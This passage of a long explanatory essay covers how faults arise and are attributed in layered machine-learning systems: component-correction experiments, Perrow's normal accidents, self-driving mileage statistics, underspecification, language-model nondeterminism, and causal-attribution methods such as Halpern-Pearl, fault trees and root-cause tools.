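Sculley and colleagues drew on experience and gave no measurements. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues measured the effect of improving components in a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises in the photograph. A language model, which never receives the photograph, turns those words into 500 likely captions, and a reranker picks the caption that best matches the photograph.

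Rebuilding each component would have been slow and expensive. The researchers instead paid crowd workers to correct a component's output by hand, fed the corrections into the rest of the system, and had workers judge the captions that came out. They did this for 1,000 images:

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
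| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the detector's activities made the captions slightly worse. The difference was only seven images in 1,000, which could be chance, but individual captions show how a correction can make a caption worse. Given the right activity, the language model sometimes failed to produce a sensible sentence and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After a worker removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse because the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead.

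On average, though, better components did make a better system, and correcting all three helped most. The designers were wrong about where to start, because they had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker.

A system can get worse after a component is improved even if the later components are retrained on the corrected input, which nobody did in this experiment. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, tested retraining on a system that detects cars and pedestrians by estimating distances from a pair of cameras. They replaced the distance estimator with one that had a lower error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors on the new estimates. One car detector's score, on a scale where 100 is perfect, still fell from 39.91 to 38.75, probably because the new estimator was better at short distances but worse at long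 ones, and most cars in the data were fairly far away.

A pedestrian detector's score fell much more, from 34.42 to 27.64, even though its test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new estimator was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that distant pedestrians in the training data were the cause. The new estimator made these pedestrians' shapes noisier, which could have made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like at any distance. When the researchers removed those examples and retrained the detector, it scored 34.20 with the new estimator and 30.53 with the old one. This result explained much of the unexpected loss. A second pedestrian detector's score on the same measure had hardly changed in the original test, so the effect also depended on which detector followed the estimator.

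The evidence is more mixed for newer systems, which chain language models together. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model, such as a planning instruction, a memory and access to tools. On questions that require several facts, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference almost vanished. Liu attributes the loss to interference between components, but a formula that gave each addition a fixed effect, whatever else was present, predicted the small model's scores better than one that included interactions. Much of the loss therefore came from additions that were unhelpful for that task in most combinations, which is easier to predict than a loss caused by interactions.

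*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 percentage points when one language-model stage passes its work to the next. But both of its real benchmarks are mathematical, and the loss looked smaller on the only other task that allowed a clean measurement.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Engineers can usually repair a dependence once they have found it, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some technologies they cannot find all the dangerous ones in time. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a lamp in the control room reflected the command to close the valve, not the valve's position. The operators believed the valve had closed, misread the other signs and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

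Perrow held that two properties together make such accidents inevitable. One is interactive complexity, where components affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last and leaves little slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads to another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. In a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine faster than people can make sense of them. Perrow called these accidents normal because they arise from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

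He also doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, since each device adds interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added late as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Uber's car had a milder version of this problem. Its one-second hold on braking was supposed to provide slack, but it also added a rule that could interact badly with the others.

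Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Perrow had argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and that no organisation can have both. On the carriers, the Berkeley researchers found something close to both. The formal hierarchy was strict, but in busy periods whoever had the relevant expertise made the decisions, and even junior sailors could stop a landing that looked unsafe. Constant training and overlapping checks also helped.

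Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile launch from Cuba because a test tape simulating an attack was running just as a real satellite came over the horizon. No war followed, so a believer in high reliability can still argue that the system as a whole held.

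Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component meets its specification, and it can do so even during a disaster. Her best-known example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Most probably, the legs jolted the landing sensors as they unfolded, and the software mistook the signal for a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still far above the ground. The legs, sensors and software all behaved as their designers intended. In a 2009 article, Leveson, Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll also objected that Perrow's categories are too broad to show that accidents are inevitable, because engineers can reduce complexity and coupling through design. Against the Berkeley researchers, they argued that carrier landings are a poor test of Perrow's theory because they are well understood and the crew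 can usually send an aircraft round again.

Leveson recommends that engineers start from constraints the whole system must satisfy, then ask how each layer could violate them. In the braking example, the constraint is that the car must begin braking at a true distance of at least 20 metres. Anyone changing the detector would have to check the change against that constraint, and would find the conflict even if nobody had foreseen it.

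Leveson's objection seems right for failures that engineers can write constraints against in advance, and probably many dangerous interactions are of that kind. Perrow's argument is stronger for the rest. But his thesis is hard to test, since years without an accident don't refute it. It also concerns whole classes of technology, so it gives no reason to think that a particular accident was unforeseeable or that investigators can't explain it later, and they did explain Three Mile Island in great detail.

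### How many miles would a test need?

Running the whole system for a long time can reveal interactions that nobody thought of, but for rare and serious failures the time required is enormous. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

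Let F be the chance of a death in one mile of driving. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To have confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, a tester needs that chance to fall to 1 − C:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

Because F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and the formula becomes

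n = −ln(1 − C) / F.

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet with the same death rate would have only a 5 percent chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05), or about 3.00, divided by 0.0000000109). A fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than theirs. Kalra and Paddock estimated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

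More demanding questions require far more driving, while less severe events require far less because they are more common:

| What the tester wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
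| Rate 20 percent better than human drivers' (with an 80 percent chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These distances were out of reach in 2016, when Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode in six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It had driven 50 million of them since March, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in early July.

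That does not settle the question about deaths, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a federal crash report of a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death on the record, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes as a separate category.

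Waymo's mileage now exceeds every figure in the injury and crash columns. The company calculates that its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo made the comparison itself, excluded motorways, and covered places with almost no snow. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, supports the general result. It examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives its figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', according to Clubic.

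Pooling years of driving also assumes that the miles are comparable. Strigini (2025) explained in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND calculation treats the system and its use as unchanging. According to another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, this is normally false, but the calculation still gives a best case. If a safety claim lacks enough support even when every past mile counts, it has less when some of those miles are irrelevant. Waymo's total covers many software versions, including the August 2025 release that the company blames for the school bus violations. Miles driven before that release could not have revealed a fault that the release introduced.

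An overall rate also gives little information about which situations are dangerous. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to an injury count, however often it does so. Koopman argued in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety figures can make unusual cases and minor incidents seem less important. The cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a serious fault that nobody has noticed.

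Testing combinations deliberately, instead of waiting for them to occur on the road, soon becomes unmanageable, because just twenty on/off settings give more than a million combinations. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because its obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

Companies can also monitor a system after release, but they rarely monitor all of it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found none that covered an entire working system. Most monitoring focuses on the stage where the model produces its output, so an error that enters earlier can pass through a model that works correctly and look like the model's fault. Only nine of the 78 sources that proposed a monitoring method or tool had evaluated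 it in live use.

### Equal test scores, different models

Two models can get the same test score and still behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data. Minor details, such as the random numbers at the start of training, then determine which model a company gets.

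D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with the early weeks of an epidemic. If each infected person infects 0.5 others a day and stays infectious for 5 days on average, cases grow at a rate of 0.5 − 1/5 = 0.3 a day. If each person instead infects 0.4 others a day and stays infectious for 10 days, the rate is 0.4 − 1/10, which is also 0.3. Both models fit early case counts equally well, but in the standard equations about 23 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first model and about 40 percent in the second. More early case counts would not help much to choose between the models, but a separate measurement of how long people stay infectious would.

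Learned models that perform alike on a standard test can perform differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. The copies' accuracy was almost identical on the standard test but varied much more on pixelated versions of the pictures. Models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina also agreed closely on the usual test but diverged on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

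In a layered system, a new copy of a model can cause trouble even if it is no worse than the old one. It may make just as many mistakes but different ones, and a planner tuned around the old mistakes may handle the new ones badly. Targeted tests, such as running every candidate model on pictures from an unfamiliar camera, can reveal some of these differences before release, but only if someone thinks of the right test.

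### What Rice's theorem rules out

If tests always leave gaps, engineers might hope to prove that a program is safe. People who consider software inherently unpredictable sometimes cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever outputting the command to accelerate. Rice proved that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has the property.

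A perfect checker for the acceleration command can't exist, because it could be used to solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. He showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. To find out whether some program P finishes, one could write a new program that first runs P, without letting it issue commands, and then outputs "accelerate". The new program would accelerate only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would show whether P finishes.

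Despite the theorem, engineers can prove that a particular braking routine always responds to a certain input, and they have proved similar properties of much larger programs. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or restrict themselves to programs that are easier to check. A neural network with fixed weights is usually one of these, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input and then stops. In a 2017 paper, Guy Katz and colleagues used a method called Reluplex to prove several properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 internal units.

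A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state the machine can be in, but there are too many. Just 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody can state exactly which patterns of light amount to a pedestrian. These are serious practical limits on predicting what a car will do, but they don't follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from explaining a crash that has already happened, because a past run is finite and investigators have to follow only that one.

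### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Investigators often want to replay a failure by running the recorded event through the same software again. But a language model may give a different answer to an identical prompt. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time, but in practice it often varies.

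The problem starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a calculator that keeps only three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions. The differences usually don't matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and every later token then builds on a different text.

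In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the order of additions changes between runs because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people sent requests at the same time.

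The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open-weight model from the Qwen family and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight. When the researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition didn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the variation disappeared when they removed the suspected cause. The repair also slowed the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating the answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of the repair, compared with 26 seconds normally.

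The variation is therefore not inherent to language models, and an organisation that runs its own model can largely remove it if it accepts slower answers and keeps the software and hardware the same. A customer who rents a model can't recreate the original batch, because it depended on other customers' requests.

An investigator should therefore be careful with a single replay, because a good result doesn't show that the original run went well. Repeating the prompt many times helps estimate how often the failure occurs, but rare failures are still easy to miss. A failure that happens in eight runs out of 1,000 has about a 45 percent chance of not appearing in 100 replays. If the system saved its original answer, the investigator at least knows what the next component received and can replay the rest of the chain from there.

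### Do deployed algorithms rewrite themselves?

Most deployed models keep the same weights from one release to the next. Popular accounts often suggest otherwise, describing deployed software as rewriting itself from moment to moment, which goes further than Smith's worry about algorithms that keep learning.

Some systems do learn in use. Wu and colleagues note that companies may update the models that personalise content every few hours. The process can still be orderly if the company fixes the update rule in advance and saves each version. A chatbot that keeps notes on a user is a middle case, which people easily mistake for learning. It may answer differently next week with the same weights, because the notes have become part of its input.

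*OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026), a study of an automated share-picking system, separates these cases: a frozen system, one that adapts by a rule set in advance, and one that people change as they see fit. The system in the study was of the third kind. Its trading account did badly for part of 2026 and then recovered. According to the records, the code and settings changed during the bad period, so the poor results cannot be attributed simply to a fixed model in a difficult market. AI agents wrote most of the changes to the trading engine, but humans set the tasks, and the agents were not authorized to deploy anything themselves.

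Liu and Chen could not establish a single cause for the losses. Nobody had kept a full record of which software version produced each recommendation, so they could not tell whether the bad recommendations had come from one version or several.

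## How can blame be divided among interacting components?

Even with a full record of software versions, Liu and Chen would have needed a rule to decide which of several changes counted as causes of the trading losses. The usual rule is the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test. Under it, a factor is a cause if the failure would not have happened without that factor, so the corrected detector and the planner's old setting both count as causes in the earlier braking example.

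### Two failed sensors

Suppose a car brakes only if its lidar and its camera both report an obstacle. One night mud covers the lidar and glare blinds the camera, so both miss a pedestrian and the car hits her. If either sensor had worked, the other would still have missed her and the car would not have braked. An investigator who took the sensors one at a time, asking whether the car would have braked if that sensor had worked, would therefore clear them both. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

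The result depends on how the designers combined the sensors. If either sensor alone could have triggered the brakes, the car would have hit the pedestrian only if both had failed, so each failure would pass the test.

The test also fails when one cause takes effect before another can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later anyway, the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause.

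### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 to handle such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. An investigator first writes down a model M, which has a variable for each relevant fact and equations for how the variables depend on one another. The context u is the set of outside circumstances on that occasion. In the 2015 version, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

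- The facts and the outcome both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context.
- Some change to X, with certain other facts held as they were, removes the outcome. There is a different value x′, and a set of variables W with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. The arrow means forcing a variable to a value, and ¬ means "not".
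- X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, as it can be, the second condition for a single fact is the ordinary but-for test. In the bottle example, W has to include the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause.

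For the two sensors, let L = 1 if the lidar fails, C = 1 if the camera fails and N = 1 if the car doesn't brake. Since either failure prevents braking, N = max(L, C). On the night of the crash all three equal 1. Setting only L or only C to 0 leaves N = 1, but setting both to 0 gives N = 0. The pair of failures is therefore the cause, and each failure is part of it. If either sensor alone could trigger the brakes, the equation would be N = min(L, C), and each failure would be a cause on its own.

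Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each failure is a cause in both designs, because the investigator can suppose that other variables had different values. If the camera had worked, the lidar's failure alone would have decided whether the car braked.

Even with the 2015 version, the answer depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have started alone, which has the same structure as the two sensors. For the car, we could add the variables "only the lidar failed", "only the camera failed" and "both failed", and let any of them prevent braking. The first two are false because both sensors failed. If we hold them false and repair the lidar, "both failed" also becomes false, and nothing in the model prevents braking. The lidar's failure is now a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result,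 arguing that someone who includes such variables presumably cares how the failure came about. He also writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best he can do is show that a definition is useful.

The definition also doesn't separate faults from ordinary background conditions. A police officer stopping traffic at that spot would have prevented the crash, so the officer's absence counts as a cause. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed ignoring any alternative that is less normal than what happened. This excludes the officer's absence but keeps the muddy lidar as a cause. But the ranking of what is normal has to come from outside the definition, such as from a safety standard or a traffic law, and people who disagree about the standard will reach different conclusions about the cause.

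### How hard is it to find the causes?

Applying the definition to many components can take a lot of computing. Each component can be part of the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value, or respond freely to the change. Twenty components with two states each therefore have 3²⁰ possible arrangements, or about 3.5 billion.

Computer scientists classify such problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even though finding one may take very long. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves every case of them quickly. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) reports that deciding whether one fact caused another is NP-complete under the 2001 definition if every variable has two values.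 If variables can have more values, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means that even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. The paper also proved that the problem falls into another class at that higher level, D₂ᵖ, under the 2005 definition.

Checking causality under the 2015 definition is easier, though still hard. According to *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019), the task is complete for D₁ᵖ, a class of problems that combine an NP question with a co-NP question. The investigator has to find a change that removes the outcome (the NP part) and show that no smaller change would remove it (the co-NP part).

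These are worst cases, and many real models have a structure that helps. Engineers in aerospace and nuclear power have long used fault trees, diagrams that connect component failures to a system failure through AND and OR. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies the Halpern-Pearl definitions to these diagrams. Its example is a lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. The public can watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell, or the operator can watch the camera directly. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both miss the fish. Engineers call {electricity} and {public, operator} minimal cut sets because each is enough to cause the failure and contains nothing unnecessary.

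Suppose all three fail on the same day. Restoring the electricity alone would not open the lock, because nobody has noticed the fish. Someone would also have to alert either the public or the operator. Under the 2015 definition, the failure therefore has two causes, {electricity, public} and {electricity, operator}, and neither is a minimal cut set.

In a tree built only from AND and OR gates, repairing a component can never cause a failure, so checking one proposed cause is easy. To check a set of ten failures, an investigator repairs all ten in the model and confirms that the system works. The investigator then undoes each repair separately, keeping the other nine in place, and confirms that the system fails again. This takes 11 calculations. Listing every cause can still be impractical. For example, a system might have ten pairs of components and fail whenever both members of any pair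 fail. If all 20 components have failed, preventing the system failure requires repairing one member of every pair. There are 1,024 ways to choose these components, and each choice is a separate cause.

### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

In the lock example, a power cut alone reproduces the failure, but restoring the power alone does not prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) use this difference to define two kinds of explanation in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of elements that reproduces the failure when everything else is absent. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome.

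They illustrate both kinds of explanation with a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. In one scene the car crashes at obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone reproduce the crash, but so do obstacles 1, 5 and 6, so the car still crashes if only obstacle 3 is removed. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, although those two obstacles could not have caused it alone. An engineer who wants to make more test cases needs to know which obstacles are enough to reproduce the crash, while one who wants to prevent it needs to know which obstacles to remove.

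Yaacov and colleagues treat the neural network as a black box and learn about it only by running the simulation. Their algorithm first removes random groups of obstacles, 50 times in the main experiment, and records which removals change the outcome. It gives each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that includes it and whose removal changed the outcome. It then removes obstacles from the original scene in order of score until the outcome changes, and puts back any whose removal was not needed for that change.

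The researchers generated 100 crashes on each of 15 tracks in two simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene, and did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle that the car hit. The algorithm needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, but the reduction varied widely. In one setting it took 97 runs instead of 447, and in another 324 instead of 340. The researchers also used the explanations to look for small changes to a scene that would let the car pass. On a straight track with 19 obstacles in the more realistic simulator, they succeeded in 70 percent of cases with 100 runs, compared with 30 percent for random search and 25 percent for an existing method called DeCaF. In the simpler simulator, random search with 400 runs also avoided every crash, though it usually changed the scene more.

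The algorithm's score estimates what Hana Chockler and Halpern call the degree of responsibility. In the example where either sensor's failure prevents braking, each failure has a degree of 1/2, because preventing the crash takes two repairs. If either sensor alone can trigger the brakes, each failure has a degree of 1, and the total is 2. These degrees measure how close a component is to making the difference by itself, so they are not shares of a fixed amount of blame. Many explanation tools instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory, which add up to a fixed total.

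All of these explanations are about obstacles. Even a car with a badly designed planner would get through an empty track, and the explanation would not mention the planner. The same reasoning can apply to components if someone can replace each with a corrected version, as Nushi and colleagues did by hand with the captioning system. By running its September 2018 software, Uber found a set of changes that avoided the Tempe crash, but not necessarily a smallest set.

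### Blame weights from disturbed inputs

Replacing components one by one requires knowing what each should have produced. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) avoids this requirement with metamorphic tests, which compare a system's outputs on an input and on a slightly altered copy. For example, if a tester adds artificial fog to a photograph, the detector should not find new objects. The objects it still finds should keep their labels, and their outlines should overlap the old ones by more than 90 percent. The tester can check these rules without knowing what is in the photograph.

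Each component has its own rules, and a run fails if any component breaks one. The failure contribution of component i, FCᵢ, is the share of failed runs in which that component broke a rule. Dividing by the total for all m components gives its blame weight:

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + … + FCₘ).

If a detector breaks a rule in 80 of 100 failed runs and a classifier in 40, their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Even if the detector caused all 40 of the classifier's errors by passing on badly cropped pictures, the classifier would still get a third of the blame. The published algorithm also adds to a component's count if it ran on only one of the two inputs. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector in one input, the detector doesn't call the sign classifier, but the classifier's count still goes up.

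Chowdhury and D'Souza tested a railway inspection system with one detector and five classifiers, only two of which ran. The detector had the highest weight under all ten kinds of disturbance they list. This may be partly because the detector runs on every picture, while a classifier runs only when the detector finds the right kind of object. The published weights are also hard to interpret because they should add up to 1 for each disturbance, but the fog weights (0.45, 0.30 and 0.10) add up to 0.85, and those for one kind of noise add up to only about 0.1.

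In a second experiment, SETA estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers working side by side to within two percentage points each. It identified a custom network as the least accurate, although VGG16 was less accurate by 0.16 points, a difference that hardly matters. Because classifiers working side by side don't pass errors to one another, the experiment gives little evidence about whether SETA can find the source of an error in a chain. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the weights as correlational rather than causal.

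### The first anomaly, the strongest anomaly and the source

Suppose an online shop runs as several small programs, which engineers call microservices. For each order, the checkout program sends a request to a payment program to charge the customer. The checkout program waits up to half a second for a response and makes up to four attempts. At 4:19 the payment program runs short of processor time, and its responses take 0.6 seconds instead of 0.2. The checkout program now abandons each attempt just before the response arrives. An order that used to take a quarter of a second now takes two seconds and then fails.

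| Component | Time | What the records show | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | 4:01 | Twice the usual connections for two minutes | Unrelated |
| Payment program | 4:19 | Answers take 3 times as long | Source |
| Checkout program | 4:19 | Orders take 8 times as long and all fail | Symptom |

Looking for the first anomaly leads an engineer to the database, while looking for the strongest leads to checkout. Giving the payment program more processor time would let the orders through, but smoothing out the database's connections would not. Raising checkout's limit from half a second to one second would also let them through, so the counterfactual test identifies the half-second limit as a cause too. Calling the processor shortage the root cause is therefore partly a choice about what to repair.

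In *EviRCA*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a diagnostic tool makes such mistakes. They used a benchmark of 335 failure cases from a bank, a telecommunications company and an online market, each with half an hour of records. Depending on the question, the tool had to name the time of the fault, the component, the reason or some combination. The tool first uses ordinary code to reduce the records to a short list of anomalies, then a language model chooses among them and can request more detail.

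EviRCA answered 43.9 percent of the cases correctly with one language model and 40.6 percent with another, whereas earlier methods using the same models reached at most 15.2 percent. In most of its errors, the relevant evidence was on the list. When it failed on cases with a single fault, the true component was missing from the list 22.5 percent of the time. In 35 percent of these failures, the component was listed but the model chose another one further along the chain with a stronger anomaly. In 21 percent it gave the wrong reason, and in 14 percent it misread how the fault had spread. In each company, both models failed on more than 80 percent of the cases that at least one of them got wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that the evidence itself is often ambiguous, but the two models were of similar ability and a much stronger one might do better.

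One of the telecommunications cases shows how timing and comparison can help locate a fault. Two databases had brief spikes in connections at about 4:01, but the service as a whole did not slow down until 4:19, so the model ruled them out. A program in a container (an isolated environment that shares a machine with others) used unusually high processor time from 4:19. The machine was also busier than usual, but a neighbouring container on it was healthy. A fault in the whole machine should have affected both containers, so the model correctly blamed the first one.

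### One explainer or several?

A single language model that reads every record can also confuse a symptom with its source. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each part of a household robot its own explainer. For example, the navigation explainer reads the navigation logs, and the explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model. A selector picks the explainer for the part that failed or, if nothing failed, the one that best fits the user's question.

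The researchers staged 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a faulty plan, and collected 180 explanations from each of three methods:

| Method | Names the root cause | Includes a false claim | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One selected explainer | 97% | 7% | 1.7 seconds |
| All explainers, then a combined answer | 92% | 32% | 10.1 seconds |
| One central language model | 73% | 28% | 7.9 seconds |

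Combining all the explainers found nearly as many root causes but added many errors. When the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger, the combined answer gave that reason but wrongly added that the robot's plan was faulty.

HEXAR's 97 percent is not comparable with EviRCA's results, because the researchers had caused each problem themselves and knew which part to blame. The explainers also depended little on one another, and three of the researchers graded the answers, though without knowing which method had produced them. The selector chose the wrong explainer only once, when a user asked why the robot hadn't gone to the living room. It chose the navigation explainer, but the planner had left out that step, so the navigation program never received the instruction. This kind of mistake could be much more common in a system with more layers.

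### What these methods assume

To test one component's effect, an investigator must be able to change it without changing the others. Entanglement makes the results of such a change misleading. In the braking example, correcting the detector's error causes the crash, so an ordinary fault tree cannot represent the crash with that error as one of its failures. If engineers train several stages together, a stage may have no correct output of its own to substitute.

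Halpern's definition also applies only to models without feedback. An investigator can represent a feedback loop by giving each component a separate variable for each moment, but ten components over 100 moments require 1,000 variables.

The experiments also relied on repeatable runs. Yaacov and colleagues assumed that only the scene affected what the simulated car did, and Chowdhury and D'Souza ran their systems deterministically. A language model on a shared server gives answers that vary between runs, so the investigator has to compare failure rates before and after a repair. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 8 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000, the investigator needs nearly 6,000 runs of each version. The comparison is harder with AI agents that choose their own next steps, because a small early change can lead to an entirely different series of actions.

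Someone also has to specify what correct behaviour is, or at least which faults are possible. EviRCA chose from fixed lists of components and reasons and was given the number of faults in each case, which on-call engineers usually don't know. Its list of anomalies was also poor at picking up network faults in the online market. In 89.6 percent of the network cases that EviRCA got wrong in that market, the true component was not on the list, so a better language model could not have found it there.

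A metamorphic test needs less information, but it checks only whether outputs are consistent. A detector that mislabels a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle in both clear weather and fog still passes.

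## Why did experts disagree about Toyota's acceleration and the 2010 Flash Crash?

Most methods for dividing blame among components require investigators to rerun the system. Nobody could rerun the Toyota crash that went to trial in Oklahoma, or the Flash Crash. But neither dispute was about a learned model. Engineers had written Toyota's throttle software by hand, and the trading program at the centre of the official Flash Crash account followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

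### NASA's search for an electronic cause

In older cars, a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls how much air enters the engine. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the linkage with sensors, a motor and software. Some drivers later reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, and in March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible.

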